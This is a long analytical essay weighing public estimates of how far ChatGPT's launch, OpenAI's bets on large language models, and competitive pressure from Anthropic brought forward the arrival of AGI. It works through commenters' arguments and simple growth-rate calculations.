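Habryka accepted Christiano's conversion but not the assumption that all AI money counts equally. He expected a good part of ChatGPT's $10 billion to go directly towards AGI, whereas much other AI money pays for applications. He guessed that the $10 billion would shorten timelines 3–5 times as much per dollar as other AI investment. A 2–5% increase in investment would then have the effect of a 6–25% increase. With spending tripling yearly, the formula gives a reduction of about 3 to 10.5 weeks.

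Some such adjustment was reasonable, because Habryka had first described the $10 billion as equivalent to investment in capabilities research but had then compared it with a total that included much else. It is less clear that the adjustment should be as large as five. He had previously guessed that a dollar spent on applications speeds up AGI a tenth as much as a dollar spent on AGI research. On that assumption, money spent entirely on AGI research can count five times as much as the average AI dollar only if no more than about 11% of all AI money already goes to such research. For a multiplier of three, the limit is about 26%. Some of the new money at Google and Microsoft was also bound to go into search engines and office software, which would lower the multiplier further.

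To get from there to 8–16 weeks, Habryka added a small chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to the race between companies. He also thought the first $10 billion would probably attract more investment. He didn't put a number on either, but together they would have to add about five weeks to each end of the range, as much as a 10% chance of a full year's acceleration would add. That isn't absurd for a race between two of the world's richest companies, but roughly a third to two thirds of his total then rests on a scenario he didn't spell out.

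Apart from shorter timelines, Habryka mainly worried that ChatGPT would bring more companies into the field. He considered Google and Microsoft less careful than the existing AGI labs and thought their commitment to AI would make regulation harder to pass. Another commenter thought regulation might become easier to pass, because large companies sometimes welcome rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow, and because sudden advances might alarm the public. If regulation later slows AI down, it would undo some of the acceleration from ChatGPT, but neither man's estimate seems to include this.

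### Was it RLHF?

Habryka gave RLHF at least half the credit for ChatGPT's impact. Christiano thought supervised fine-tuning would have done nearly as well, and put more weight on how OpenAI had designed and released the product. OpenAI had made ChatGPT easy to try and had trained it to talk directly with ordinary users, whereas its earlier models had been mainly for developers.

Other commenters had mixed views. One thought a journalist or investor would have been just as impressed by a chatbot built with imitation and clever prompting, as long as it was free and convenient. Another had run small Turing tests on text-davinci-002, the earlier of the two OpenAI models that Christiano compared, and found its conversation unimpressive, but ChatGPT seemed clearly better to him on the day it came out. A third found the two about equally convenient and was struck mainly by ChatGPT's longer memory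 within a conversation, which may have had nothing to do with RLHF.

Comparing text-davinci-002 with its successor, text-davinci-003, doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF very well. OpenAI may have trained the newer model on different data. And it had trained the older one to imitate outputs that human reviewers had rated highly, which some people would also call RLHF, so the comparison is between two ways of learning from human ratings. It suggests that OpenAI could have done without the more elaborate method, in which a second model predicts people's preferences, but it's weaker evidence that OpenAI could have done without human ratings altogether.

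Habryka's better argument was that developers would have struggled to write enough good examples to keep a model from saying controversial things, the biggest problem with earlier chatbots. Another commenter partly agreed, guessing that RLHF improved good answers only modestly but did more to prevent bad ones, and that companies decide what to release largely on the basis of the bad ones. Preventing bad answers would barely affect an average test score. It would also matter little to a user who generates five answers and picks the best, since they can ignore an occasional terrible one.

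Bing's chatbot seemed to support Habryka, but one commenter, following Gwern, thought Microsoft had trained it badly. It often repeated itself, unlike text-davinci-002 and an early-2022 version of Google's LaMDA, even though neither of those used RLHF in the narrow sense. Habryka conceded that poor data was a plausible explanation, but offered to bet that if Microsoft tried to fix the chatbot with supervised training alone, it would still fail much more badly than ChatGPT.

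The industry's later choices support Habryka's narrow technical point. *Open problems and fundamental limitations of RLHF*, a survey of more than 250 papers, calls RLHF the central method for fine-tuning the leading models and names GPT-4, Claude, Google's Bard and Meta's Llama-2. Companies under pressure to ship products would have had little reason to choose the more complicated method if the simpler one worked just as well. But by then they had all seen ChatGPT succeed, and a modest advantage would have been enough to make them copy its method, so their choice doesn't show that a slightly worse chatbot would have failed to attract the public in 2022.

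### Who else would have built it, and when?

Christiano was sure that somebody would eventually have used RLHF. Based on conversations at OpenAI before he worked on it, he thought somebody was almost certain to try reinforcement learning on language models. But he recalls that before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he talked to considered it impractical to train AI with expensive human evaluations. This suggests that the early work changed some minds, and that other developers might have started later without it.

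Habryka recalled, though he admitted he might be misremembering, that Christiano had argued before ChatGPT's release that if a lack of RLHF were holding back commercial products, more people interested in capabilities would already be working on it. If he remembered correctly, ChatGPT is evidence against relying on that kind of argument, because a method few companies had pursued became standard soon afterwards.

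He also complained that people who worked on RLHF had previously said it might well not happen without them, but now said that others would have done it anyway. Another commenter argued that if others would have done the work, it did neither good nor harm. Christiano answered that doing something sooner, or in a different way, is the main effect anyone has in science and engineering. He's right, but that applies to harms as much as to benefits. If RLHF gave safety researchers a year's head start, it may have given product developers a similar one, unless they had no use for it until later. Christiano did say that OpenAI was doing RLHF before it mattered much commercially.

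ChatGPT's effect on the date of AGI depends on how long the public and investors would otherwise have kept underrating language models. Christiano suggested asking how many dollars of investment ChatGPT had brought forward, and by how much time. He expected that GPT-4, which OpenAI released about 15 weeks after ChatGPT, would have made people take notice if nothing else had.

The earlier formula for a delayed acceleration gives a rough estimate of how much later AGI would arrive if the public noticed 15 weeks later. Suppose, for illustration, that spending doubles each year before the public notices and triples each year afterwards. If spending alone drives progress, AGI is delayed by about 5.5 weeks. If other causes contribute as much as the faster spending growth does, the delay is a little under three weeks, within Christiano's range of 1–4. If the public would otherwise have taken a full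 year to notice, the two delays become 19 weeks and just under ten, on either side of the middle of Habryka's range.

So their estimates differ by about as much as one would expect if one person thought a comparable surprise was a few months away and the other thought it was a year away. A few months seems more likely, since GPT-4 was on its way and Google had capable language models of its own. But without ChatGPT, OpenAI might have offered GPT-4 mainly to developers, and Google would have had little reason to hurry.

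### Revisions since January 2023

On 1 February 2023 Reuters reported an estimate by the bank UBS that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users in January, two months after launch. UBS's analysts couldn't recall a consumer internet application growing faster. Habryka posted the article in the discussion and said he had raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by 50%. He didn't say whether he meant the dollars or the weeks. A 50% increase would raise the dollar estimate to $15 billion, or 3–7.5% of his total. The estimate in weeks would rise from 8–16 to 12–24, unless the original range already took the news into account.

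The user numbers show that ChatGPT got more attention than he had expected, but they are weaker evidence about replaceability. The public might have taken to the next good chatbot just as quickly. In that case, the numbers show how much interest there was in chatbots, not how much sooner ChatGPT brought it about.

Christiano added a footnote to his post long afterwards, partly because readers had understood the post so differently. His wild guess was that his work on RLHF and early language models had accelerated AI progress by a few tenths of a per cent between 2017 and 2020, and had perhaps brought powerful AI forward by a few days. These figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days. He placed himself among the 100 people who had done most to accelerate AI, but not among the top ten. He thought it was in some sense wrong to dismiss this effect as unimportant,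 but he didn't see bringing a "ChatGPT-style wakeup" forward by a week as a major harm. He was estimating one person's contribution over four years, so the footnote doesn't replace his estimate of 1–4 weeks for the release of ChatGPT.

LessWrong's yearly review, in which users reassess older posts, could have prompted another look at Christiano's post. A hundred people reviewed posts from 2023, according to *Voting Results for the 2023 Review*. But LessWrong's *RLHF* page shows no reviews of Christiano's post, although it shows one for another post on the same list.

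### The spending that followed

By 2026 Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta were planning to spend several hundred billion dollars more a year on data centres and other capital projects than they had in 2023. An increase of $300 billion is 30 times the amount Habryka attributed to ChatGPT, which might suggest that his estimate was far too low.

That would be a mistake, because he was estimating the difference between investment with ChatGPT and investment without it, and nobody has observed investment without it. Companies were already rapidly increasing their spending on AI before ChatGPT. Since then they have also responded to GPT-4, reasoning models and customers who pay for AI that writes software. They would have built some of the data centres anyway for ordinary cloud computing. And if Christiano is right about GPT-4, much of the investment that ChatGPT prompted would have come a few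 months later without it.

Even if ChatGPT caused most of the current spending on AI, the implied shift in the time to AGI is not very large. Suppose spending is now three times what it would have been without the release. The field would then be one year ahead if spending triples every year, or 2.7 years ahead if it grows 50% a year. Progress from other causes would reduce both figures.

Even if ChatGPT only brought the boom forward, the boom gives some reason to think that $10 billion was too low an estimate of the lasting effect. If the boom adds $100 billion to annual spending each year, starting it 15 weeks earlier makes annual spending nearly $30 billion higher for as long as that growth continues. But total spending has also grown, and $30 billion is 6% of $500 billion, only slightly above the 2–5% that Christiano was willing to accept.

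## Judging a missing bet: OpenAI and large language models

Habryka and Christiano were arguing about a single product launch, and both assumed that GPT-3, GPT-4 and OpenAI itself would still have existed. The highest published estimate comes from also imagining OpenAI without its earlier bets. Andrew Critch (2023) argued in *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety*, posted on LessWrong on 24 May, that OpenAI had done more good than harm. One critic replied in the comments that OpenAI's good points didn't make up for "burning 3 to 7 years of the timeline", which is roughly 10 to 23 times the top of Habryka's range for ChatGPT.

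### What the 3 to 7 years measures

The critic guessed that if OpenAI hadn't scaled GPT-2 up into GPT-3 and hadn't invested in RLHF, the first system comparable to ChatGPT would have appeared between November 2025 and November 2029. They thought that few organisations were in a position to make either bet and that even fewer would have made it soon. They said they had eyeballed the range and weren't very confident in it, and they asked for better-informed estimates.

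The critic chose ChatGPT as the milestone because they thought it was what made the world pay attention to AI. Once something like it existed, they thought a model as impressive as GPT-4 would follow within three years, since building bigger language models would be an obvious thing to try. This is sensible, but it means the estimate is about the date of a chatbot, not of AGI. Elsewhere in the same comment, the critic treats the 3 to 7 years as lost time for safety research, and as lost years of life for everyone if AGI turns out to be fatal. Both uses assume that each year of delay to the chatbot would have delayed AGI by a full year.

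### Two simplified worlds

The critic's main disagreement with Critch was about what holds AI back, and they described two deliberately extreme worlds to explain it.

If the price of computation is the only constraint on AGI, somebody will build it once that price falls far enough, and OpenAI can't change the date. OpenAI can only make the intermediate steps happen sooner, which gives researchers models to study and gives everyone else advance notice of what is coming.

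In an insight-constrained world, the price of computation is irrelevant. The field reaches AGI through a series of steps, taken roughly in order. Some are new ideas, such as RLHF or the transformer, the network design behind modern language models. Others are expensive trials of old ideas, such as going from GPT-2 to GPT-3. Taking one step early brings forward every later step, and therefore AGI.

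Suppose AGI arrives in late 2034, twelve years after ChatGPT, and that without OpenAI's bets the first comparable chatbot would have come five years later, in late 2027. In the compute-constrained world, AGI would still have arrived in late 2034 without those bets, so OpenAI didn't shorten the time to AGI, and researchers get twelve years with such chatbots before AGI instead of seven. In the insight-constrained world, AGI would have arrived in late 2039 without the bets, so OpenAI shortened the time to AGI by five years. Researchers still get twelve years with chatbots, because the five lost years would have come before the first chatbot.

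The critic called both worlds fake and thought ours was closer to the insight-constrained one. If so, the shift in AGI should be smaller than the shift in chatbots. For a rough idea of how much smaller, suppose that cheaper computation and new insights both move the field towards AGI, that insights contribute a share s of the progress, and that they stop for D years while the world waits for somebody to make OpenAI's bet. Hardware keeps improving in the meantime, so AGI is delayed by

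D × s years.

If insights contribute half of the progress, a five-year delay to chatbots delays AGI by two and a half years, to the middle of 2037. If they contribute two thirds, the critic's range of 3 to 7 years shrinks to 2 to 4.7 years. Even these delays may be too long, because researchers at DeepMind and elsewhere would have kept having other useful ideas in the meantime. On the other hand, the formula leaves out the possibility that OpenAI's success sped up all later progress by attracting money and rivals.

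### Which world is closer to ours?

Before 2020 the field looks fairly limited by insight, since in Cottier's judgement Google and DeepMind lacked only the conviction that a GPT-3 was worth building. In a passage that Willison (2024) quotes, Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, similarly says that around 2011 he wouldn't have known what to do with a computer ten times bigger. The GPT-3 paper persuaded him that one kind of model would improve at many tasks if people simply trained a larger one. Better algorithms then became "a bonus, not a necessity", though he acknowledged that this might not last.

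If Karpathy is right, the critic's two worlds describe the periods before and after GPT-3, the insight that made computation the bottleneck. If GPT-3 had come years later, computers would have become cheaper in the meantime, and the field could have made up some of the lost time by using several years of improvement almost at once.

How much lost time the field could have made up without OpenAI's bet depends on why developers were using more computation each year. The computation used to train language models has grown sixfold a year. If a dollar buys 40% more computation each year, which is near the long-run trend for AI chips, cheaper hardware explains less than a fifth of that growth, measured in doublings. Bigger budgets explain the rest, and companies approve them after seeing smaller ones pay off. So even if compute limited progress, OpenAI may have sped up compute growth a great deal.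 The limit would imply that OpenAI had little effect on the time to AGI only if hardware prices set the pace of that growth, and for most of the past decade they haven't.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) tie insight to compute more directly. METR's time horizon (the length of task that AI systems can complete) and compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025. They combine this with a model in which investment in compute also produces better algorithms, and derive that the time horizon must grow in proportion to compute. If that's right, insights come largely from investment in compute, and the insight-constrained world is misleading too. Even so, if companies would have started building up compute five years later without OpenAI's GPT-3, AGI could be almost five years later as well.

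I think the proportionality alone is weak evidence, though, because any two quantities that grow at constant rates will appear to be in proportion, whether or not one causes the other. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on the model. Whitfill and colleagues also offer some experimental evidence, which they describe as limited.

Cheaper hardware also limits how long a good idea can go untried. Rethink Priorities put the cost of GPT-3's final training run at $12 million. If the computing power a dollar buys grew 40% a year, the same run would have cost about $4.4 million after three years and $1.1 million after seven, even without better software. At that last price, a small startup or a well-funded university group could have tried it out of curiosity. The upper end of the critic's range can be right only if nobody would have done so, or if hardly anyone would have noticed when it worked.

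### Was Google six months behind?

Another commenter on *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* agreed that OpenAI had probably shortened timelines, but thought that Google and others "were probably only ~6 months away" from releases of their own. That is much shorter than the critic's 3 to 7 years, but the two commenters seem to have imagined different scenarios. The six-month estimate is for how soon rivals would have released something, given the models they already had by the end of 2022. The critic's estimate also assumes a world without GPT-3 and RLHF, which those rivals had been able to learn from.

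Google's public announcements allow a rough test of the six months.

| Date | Event | Time from ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| January 2020 | Google describes Meena, a chatbot | 34 months before |
| May 2021 | Google presents LaMDA, a language model for conversation | 18 months before |
| April 2022 | Google describes PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters | 8 months before |
| September 2022 | DeepMind describes Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF | 2 months before |
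| November 2022 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT | |
| March 2023 | Google opens Bard, a chatbot based on LaMDA, to the public in the US and UK | 4 months after |
| May 2023 | Google moves Bard to a newer model, PaLM 2 | 5 months after |

Bard came out well within six months, but by then Google was reacting to ChatGPT. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* calls this a familiar story in technology: Google invented the key techniques behind modern AI, then was taken completely by surprise when OpenAI turned them into a product. Before ChatGPT, Google had been working on chatbots for almost three years but had offered the public only restricted demonstrations. The six-month claim is therefore believable as a statement about what Google could do, but the record gives little reason to think Google would have done it that soon without outside pressure.

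The critic also noticed that Google hadn't released PaLM as a product, though they thought it had probably been the most powerful language model in the world at one point. But they gave a 50% chance that Google would have a competitor to ChatGPT before 2024 and a 90% chance before 2025. Bard was already open to the public, so they presumably meant something better. They gave these odds after ChatGPT had shown that people wanted such a product, so the odds are consistent with an estimate of 3 to 7 years.

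A company other than Google could also have released a chatbot first. Two engineers who had worked on Meena and LaMDA left Google and founded Character.AI, which opened its chatbots to the public in September 2022, shortly before ChatGPT. They had seen GPT-3 by then, so their example doesn't cleanly show what would have happened without OpenAI. Still, Google had built Meena before the GPT-3 paper came out, and it couldn't stop frustrated staff from leaving to release something similar.

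The critic's point about RLHF also needs qualifying. OpenAI wrote its 2017 paper on human preferences with DeepMind researchers, so DeepMind knew the method from the start and later used it for Sparrow. But Irving, who had come from OpenAI, was also the last author of the Sparrow paper. Sparrow therefore shows that DeepMind could have built a chatbot with RLHF, but it is weaker evidence about whether DeepMind would have done so without OpenAI.

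Together, these estimates suggest a delay near the bottom of the critic's range or below it. The top of Cottier's interval for GPT-3's effect on scaling is 18 months. Google had LaMDA for another 18 months before ChatGPT without putting it on general release. The total is three years, which combines a pessimistic figure for the technology with a long period of corporate hesitation. That could still be too low, because Google might have hesitated for longer and Cottier left the rest of OpenAI's influence in place. I think one to three years is a better guess for the delay to a ChatGPT-like product, and seven years seems too long given how much Google and DeepMind had already built.

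### Would the extra years have been useful?

Some people in the discussion questioned the value of the lost time rather than its length. One, who mentions having proposed *The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis*, argued that most safety research done before anyone understood language models would have been a dead end. If so, OpenAI removed few useful years of safety research, even in an insight-constrained world.

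The commenter argued that language models overturned several older assumptions. Earlier writers often expected an AGI's mind to resemble a computer program more than a human mind, and argued that a capable AI would have to be an agent with its own goals. In a well-known thought experiment, a machine brings about whatever outcome its user specifies, with terrible results, because the user can never specify everything that matters. The commenter thought a machine driven by a language model would probably get the task right. They also thought research on the internal workings of language models had produced the first thing resembling experimental data about a future AGI, after a period of only theory. And they saw growing similarities between artificial networks and the brain, which they thought made it more promising to base safety methods on human psychology. For example, they hypothesized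 that people have an innate drive to satisfy the preferences of those they care about, and do so by mentally simulating what the other person would want.

A reply recast this as a claim about preparation time, which OpenAI may have lengthened even while bringing AGI closer. The effect on preparation time depends on whether language models would have come before AGI anyway, and by how long. The table applies the possibilities listed in the reply to the earlier example. In that example, chatbots arrive in 2022 and AGI in 2034, but without OpenAI's bets chatbots arrive in 2027. The dates for AGI without OpenAI are illustrative.

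| Possibility | AGI without OpenAI | Years with chatbots before AGI, without OpenAI | Effect of OpenAI on preparation time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI might have come without language models | 2036 | 0 | 12 years gained |
| Language models always come a fixed time before AGI | 2039 | 12 | No change |
| The gap varies, and OpenAI widened it | 2037 | 10 | 2 years gained |
| The gap varies, and OpenAI narrowed it | 2041 | 14 | 2 years lost |

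OpenAI looks best if AGI could have come by some other route, because researchers might then have had no useful system to study until just before AGI, or none at all. The compute-constrained world is an extreme case of OpenAI giving researchers more time with such a system before AGI. AGI comes in 2034 regardless, and researchers gain five years. OpenAI would have reduced that time if it set off a race that a slower and quieter arrival of chatbots would have avoided.

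The person who drew up the list guessed that the fixed gap was closest to the truth, because language models are impressive and useful enough to drive the development of AGI themselves. The growth in AI spending since 2022 fits this guess. But OpenAI gets no credit if the gap is fixed, because preparation time stays the same and all the years before it are lost, along with whatever research people would have done in them.

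It's possible to combine the two disagreements in one expression. Let D be the delay to language models without OpenAI, p the pass-through to AGI, and w the value of a year of safety research before language models as a fraction of a year after them. OpenAI's bets add D × (1 − p) years of research with language models and take away D years of research without them. The net gain, in years of the more useful kind, is

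D × (1 − p − w).

This is positive only if p and w add up to less than one. In the table's widened-gap case, AGI moves by three years when chatbots move by five, so p is 0.6 and the bets help if early research was worth less than 40% as much as later research. With a fixed gap, p is one and the bets can't help, even if the early research was worthless. So the "dead end" argument alone can reduce the estimated harm to zero, but a benefit requires another factor, such as the date of AGI depending partly on when hardware becomes cheap.

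It is also unclear which of OpenAI's actions gave safety researchers an earlier start. One commenter pointed out that researchers already had access to text-davinci-002 before ChatGPT and were doing good work on such models. The commenter agreed that ChatGPT had helped with research, but didn't think it had changed researchers' work very much. If that's right, preparation time began with GPT-3 and its successors, and ChatGPT brought AGI closer without giving researchers an earlier start. The argument may then excuse OpenAI's initial bet on large language models, but not its launch of ChatGPT.

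### Critch's case for OpenAI

Critch focused more on the public than on researchers. He thought OpenAI had, on balance, lowered the risk of extinction, mainly because people found its products helpful enough to use and could see what might go wrong when the products made mistakes. He thought this let society argue about AI in concrete terms. He also approved of OpenAI's testimony to Congress and of its charter, which he thought put it under strong pressure from its own staff and the public to behave well. He gave no figure for how far OpenAI had moved the date of AGI.

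He expected AGI within ten years and put humanity's chance of surviving the next fifty at about 20%, or below 10% without a major international effort to regulate AI. This is probably why public attention mattered so much to him, since governments were unlikely to make such an effort while voters regarded the subject as science fiction. Another commenter thought ChatGPT had changed voters' minds, and was glad it had come before computing power became even cheaper, because a later chatbot would have left less time to react before AGI.

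The main objection was that the public would have become alarmed anyway. A commenter relayed an argument from a private chat that people should separate the good effects of a release from the effects that wouldn't have happened without it. If nobody had released GPT-4 and the whole field had moved more slowly, some later product would have alarmed people at about the same stage of AI's development, leaving them as much time to respond as they have now. OpenAI would then deserve no credit for the alarm but would still be to blame for the race between companies.

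The commenter who passed this on wasn't fully convinced. ChatGPT, Bing's chatbot and GPT-4 had come out in rapid succession, and the commenter thought more gradual releases might have let people get used to each one without noticing how fast things were moving. I find this plausible, but it sets a demanding test for Critch's case. If OpenAI brought AGI two years closer, an earlier alarm has to lead to regulation that delays AGI by two years or makes the remaining years considerably safer.

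Critch also wanted governments to ban Microsoft from training large AI models, because he considered its releases reckless, but he remained a fan of OpenAI. A commenter found this odd, because Microsoft could act as it did only after OpenAI chose it as a partner, and the commenter thought the outcome was fairly predictable. An estimate for OpenAI as a whole should presumably include what Microsoft did with OpenAI's models. The critic's estimate of 3 to 7 years leaves this out because it stops at the first chatbot.

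Others judged OpenAI as a whole without giving a number. One commenter thought that OpenAI's founding, research and products had set off a race, and that this was clearly worse than if the company had never existed. Without OpenAI, they suggested, DeepMind might have worked slowly and quietly towards AGI and come to understand the danger before there was much hype. In June 2023, in *AI #16: AI in the UK*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a long-running series on AI news, discussed Altman's remark that he lost most sleep over the idea that launching ChatGPT might already have been a terrible mistake. Mowshowitz thought that starting OpenAI, and the path it had taken since, were more likely mistakes than ChatGPT, unless the trouble with ChatGPT was that it got everybody excited about AI.

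One reader of that post thought the greatest danger came from open-source models and labs that don't care about safety, and hoped that a careful lab would reach AGI first. Someone with this view would judge OpenAI by who would have led in its place as well as by the number of years lost.

The critic tried to account for this by guessing that OpenAI was better than about 90% of the companies that might have taken its place. They gave it credit for its charter, its unusual non-profit structure, its published plans for dealing with the risks, and its decision to keep GPT-4's technical details private. They also liked its promise to stop competing and help if a safety-conscious rival came close to AGI first, though the wording left OpenAI plenty of room to decide who qualified. They gave no credit for releasing the models to the public, because almost any company with such a product would have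 sold it. An average replacement starting 3 to 7 years later still seemed better to them. The comparison would be much closer if the delay were 1 to 3 years.

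## Competitive pressure: estimates for Anthropic

Critics of Anthropic mostly object to what it led OpenAI to do. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT, Anthropic was less than two years old and had no product on sale. Any effect Anthropic had on the date of AGI by then probably came from making OpenAI worry about competition.

One critic gave a numerical estimate of this in mid-2023, in the comments under *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)*. Holden Karnofsky (2023), a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, posted the playbook on 6 June. It listed four kinds of work that he thought could lower the risk from misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers didn't intend. One was to build a successful but careful AI lab, which could pay for safety research, develop good practices for others to copy and give safety-minded people industry experience. Karnofsky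 thought such a lab need not speed up AI much, as long as it released nothing more advanced than its competitors already had. He called helping AI labs the trickiest item on his list, and disclosed that his wife was Anthropic's president and owned significant equity in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

### Three to five months in nine

The critic answered that a second company at the frontier makes the leader "feel the heat", so it develops and releases models faster and with less care. Karnofsky agreed about the direction of the effect but expected it to be small. He thought that with lots of companies in the field, there would be plenty of pressure whatever any one of them did.

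The critic disputed that there were lots of companies, arguing that nobody else had deployed anything as good as OpenAI's and Anthropic's models and that Google hadn't been a serious competitor for seven months. In the critic's view, without Anthropic, OpenAI could have stayed at the level of ChatGPT for longer, and then at GPT-4's without adding plugins or a tool for running code. Now OpenAI would also have to respond to Anthropic's latest feature, which let Claude take in 100,000 tokens, or about 75,000 words, at once.

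When pressed for a figure, the critic guessed that over the previous nine months Anthropic's existence had led to two significant features that wouldn't otherwise have appeared, and had shortened the timeline to AGI by 3–5 months. The critic based most of the 3–5 months on the belief that OpenAI had released both ChatGPT and GPT-4 earlier than it would have without Anthropic. The critic called the estimate vague and didn't break it down by release.

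### Why OpenAI released ChatGPT when it did

Later reporting supports the critic's claim about ChatGPT. A June 2026 Reuters article, which Daily Sabah ran as *Anthropic vs OpenAI long running feud shaping the future of AI*, describes the origins of the launch. Four people familiar with the matter said OpenAI had at one point considered launching a chat assistant with GPT-4 in March 2023. In mid-November 2022, Altman heard rumours that Anthropic was working on a chatbot and told his staff to get one ready as quickly as possible. OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November.

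Kevin Roose had told a similar story in the New York Times in February 2023. In his account, which Khaleej Times reprinted as *How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race*, OpenAI had planned to release GPT-4 in early 2023 along with a few chatbots. Some executives worried that rivals would upstage them, and thought they could use an older model to collect feedback to improve GPT-4. They changed the plan, and ChatGPT came out thirteen days later.

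The two accounts agree on the timing and on OpenAI's fear of being beaten, but they differ on whom it feared, since Roose's sources spoke of rivals in general. His article appeared about two months after the event. Reuters published its account more than three years later, when both companies were preparing to list their shares and their feud was itself news. People looking back from 2026 may overstate Anthropic's part. Still, Anthropic had an unreleased chatbot in November 2022, so it fits Roose's description.

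If OpenAI would otherwise have waited for GPT-4, Anthropic brought ChatGPT forward by about 15 weeks, or 3.4 months, which is within the critic's range. But OpenAI had only considered waiting until March, and its executives had a second reason to hurry. Character.AI had already opened its chatbots to the public, and Google had one it could have released, so worry about another competitor might have led OpenAI to release ChatGPT by January anyway. If there is a two-thirds chance that Anthropic caused the full 15-week shift and a one-third chance that it had no effect, the expected shift is ten weeks.

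The claim about GPT-4 has much less support. According to Khaleej Times, OpenAI was already planning to release GPT-4 in early 2023 before executives decided to rush out a chatbot, and GPT-4 came out that March. Competition may have shaped the original plan, but neither article indicates that OpenAI later moved the release forward. In his reply to the critic, Karnofsky took the New York Times reporting to mean that OpenAI had rushed out features it would otherwise have bundled with GPT-4, so he treated GPT-4's release date as unchanged when he judged the effect.

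### The Claude that Anthropic held back

Anthropic's account of holding back the first Claude is consistent with this. Dario Amodei told reporters in early 2023 that the company had first built Claude "as a test bed for AI safety", according to The Edge Malaysia, and Anthropic began a limited test of the chatbot that January. Anthropic did hold back, but OpenAI seems to have reacted anyway because it heard about Claude.

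Some people suspected this long before the Reuters article. In an online discussion of Anthropic's restraint, one commenter put the probability at about 30% that OpenAI had developed ChatGPT largely because someone there had seen or heard about a demonstration of Claude. Another replied that there are five levels of harm, from least to most acceleration of the field: building nothing, building something in complete secrecy, building something competitors hear about, showing it off in public, and selling it. On that scale, Anthropic had stopped at the third level and OpenAI had gone to the fifth. A third commenter pointed out that with language models, knowing that something works is often most of what a competitor needs.

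The Reuters account fits part of the 30% hypothesis. Rumours about Anthropic seem to have set the launch date, but they didn't give OpenAI the idea of a chatbot. Some of its staff were already working on what they called a super-assistant, and Schulman was reportedly building a chat interface separately. Karnofsky's rule of releasing nothing more advanced than competitors have is also less protective than it sounds, because in this case OpenAI responded before Anthropic had released anything.

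Whether Anthropic delayed the AI boom or brought it forward depends on what it is compared with. An ordinary startup with a working chatbot in the spring of 2022 would probably have released it within months, and the boom might have begun that summer, so Anthropic delayed the boom relative to such a startup. If Anthropic is instead compared with no company at all, it brought the boom forward by up to 15 weeks. But without Anthropic, the people who trained Claude might have stayed at OpenAI and trained something similar there. OpenAI could then have launched a chatbot as early as it did, or earlier, without any rumour to prompt it. The critic's estimate leaves this possibility out.

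### From product months to AGI months

Karnofsky's main objection was that it is "a big leap" to assume that releasing a product N months earlier makes transformative AI (AI with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution) arrive N months earlier. He suggested that other technological breakthroughs would not have shifted by the full amount if a related product had gone on sale at a different time.

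His first reason was that scaling and research would have continued while ChatGPT remained unreleased. This is clearly right for OpenAI, because ChatGPT ran on an updated version of an old model and the company was already testing GPT-4. Launching the chatbot didn't produce a more capable system any sooner that winter.

He also thought that the companies already active before ChatGPT mattered far more than newcomers, and that they had enough money to go at nearly full speed during the few months between ChatGPT and GPT-4. But Google, at least, doesn't seem to have been going at full speed. The journalist Karen Hao reports in her book on OpenAI that Jeff Dean, then head of Google Research, urged his division to pool its computers and train one giant model, and that Google's leaders didn't adopt the idea until ChatGPT alarmed them. Meta's leaders had also shown little interest in large language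 models. A launch in March would probably have alarmed both companies only then, so part of the 15 weeks may have passed through by way of Google's and Meta's budgets.

How much a later ChatGPT launch would have delayed the AI boom depends on what makes investors and executives spend. Karnofsky described two possibilities. In one, ChatGPT created as much excitement as the field could absorb, and from then on only time limited how fast money and talent could arrive. Launching it 15 weeks later would then have delayed the boom by 15 weeks. In the other, investment depends on how impressive the best visible AI is. GPT-4 would have been just as impressive in March 2023 without ChatGPT and would have attracted as much investment, so the boom would have caught up almost at once. Improvements in image generators such as Midjourney were also drawing in money. Karnofsky guessed that the truth was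 somewhere in between.

An earlier boom would also bring AGI forward by less time than the boom itself moved. If spending doubles each year before the boom and triples each year afterwards, as in the earlier calculation for ChatGPT, starting the boom a year earlier brings AGI forward by between about a fifth and just over a third of a year. The table applies these fractions to the critic's range.

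| Boom starts earlier by | AGI sooner, if other causes of progress matter as much as spending | AGI sooner, if spending alone drives progress | AGI sooner, with full pass-through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.4 weeks | 4.8 weeks | 13 weeks |
| 15 weeks (ChatGPT's wait for GPT-4) | 2.8 weeks | 5.5 weeks | 15 weeks |
| 5 months | 4.0 weeks | 8.0 weeks | 22 weeks |

If investment falls halfway between Karnofsky's two possibilities, the boom starts about 7.5 weeks earlier instead of 15, and AGI comes 1.4 to 2.8 weeks sooner. These figures depend on invented growth rates, but only fairly extreme rates would bring the result close to full pass-through. Spending would have to have been almost flat before ChatGPT, with almost nothing else driving progress.

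Karnofsky's last offsetting factor was regulation. If ChatGPT had come later, policymakers would have started paying attention to AI later. He thought their response might depend on calendar time more than research does, since governments need time to react to hype whatever the state of the technology. Anyone who expects regulation to slow AI down would therefore subtract something from the shift. That's reasonable in principle, but there is little sign of a slowdown so far. Epoch AI's index of capabilities rose faster from 2024, so the offset would have to come from rules that slow AI later.

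The critic thought Anthropic's influence on regulation would be bad in any case, because a lab that wants to stay at the frontier will struggle to attract investors and talented staff while loudly calling for everyone to slow down. The critic also complained that the labs wanted to wait until tests showed a model to be dangerous, whereas most industries have to show that a product is safe. Karnofsky replied that large companies have often supported rules that slow their whole industry, because such rules needn't hurt one company more than another. If the critic is right, an estimate of how much Anthropic shortened the time to AGI should include the delay from a political slowdown that never happened. Neither estimated how many months that would be.

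### Does the effect compound?

The critic agreed that product time and AGI time are different, but regarded N months as a lower bound on how much an early release shortens the time to AGI. The critic argued that an early release brings earlier investment, more demand for chips and more talent, that better AI then helps to build better AI, and that all of these effects reinforce one another.

Karnofsky didn't see how this could work. He reasoned that everything on the critic's list was nearly certain to happen before transformative AI, so if all of it happened three months early, transformative AI should come at most three months early.

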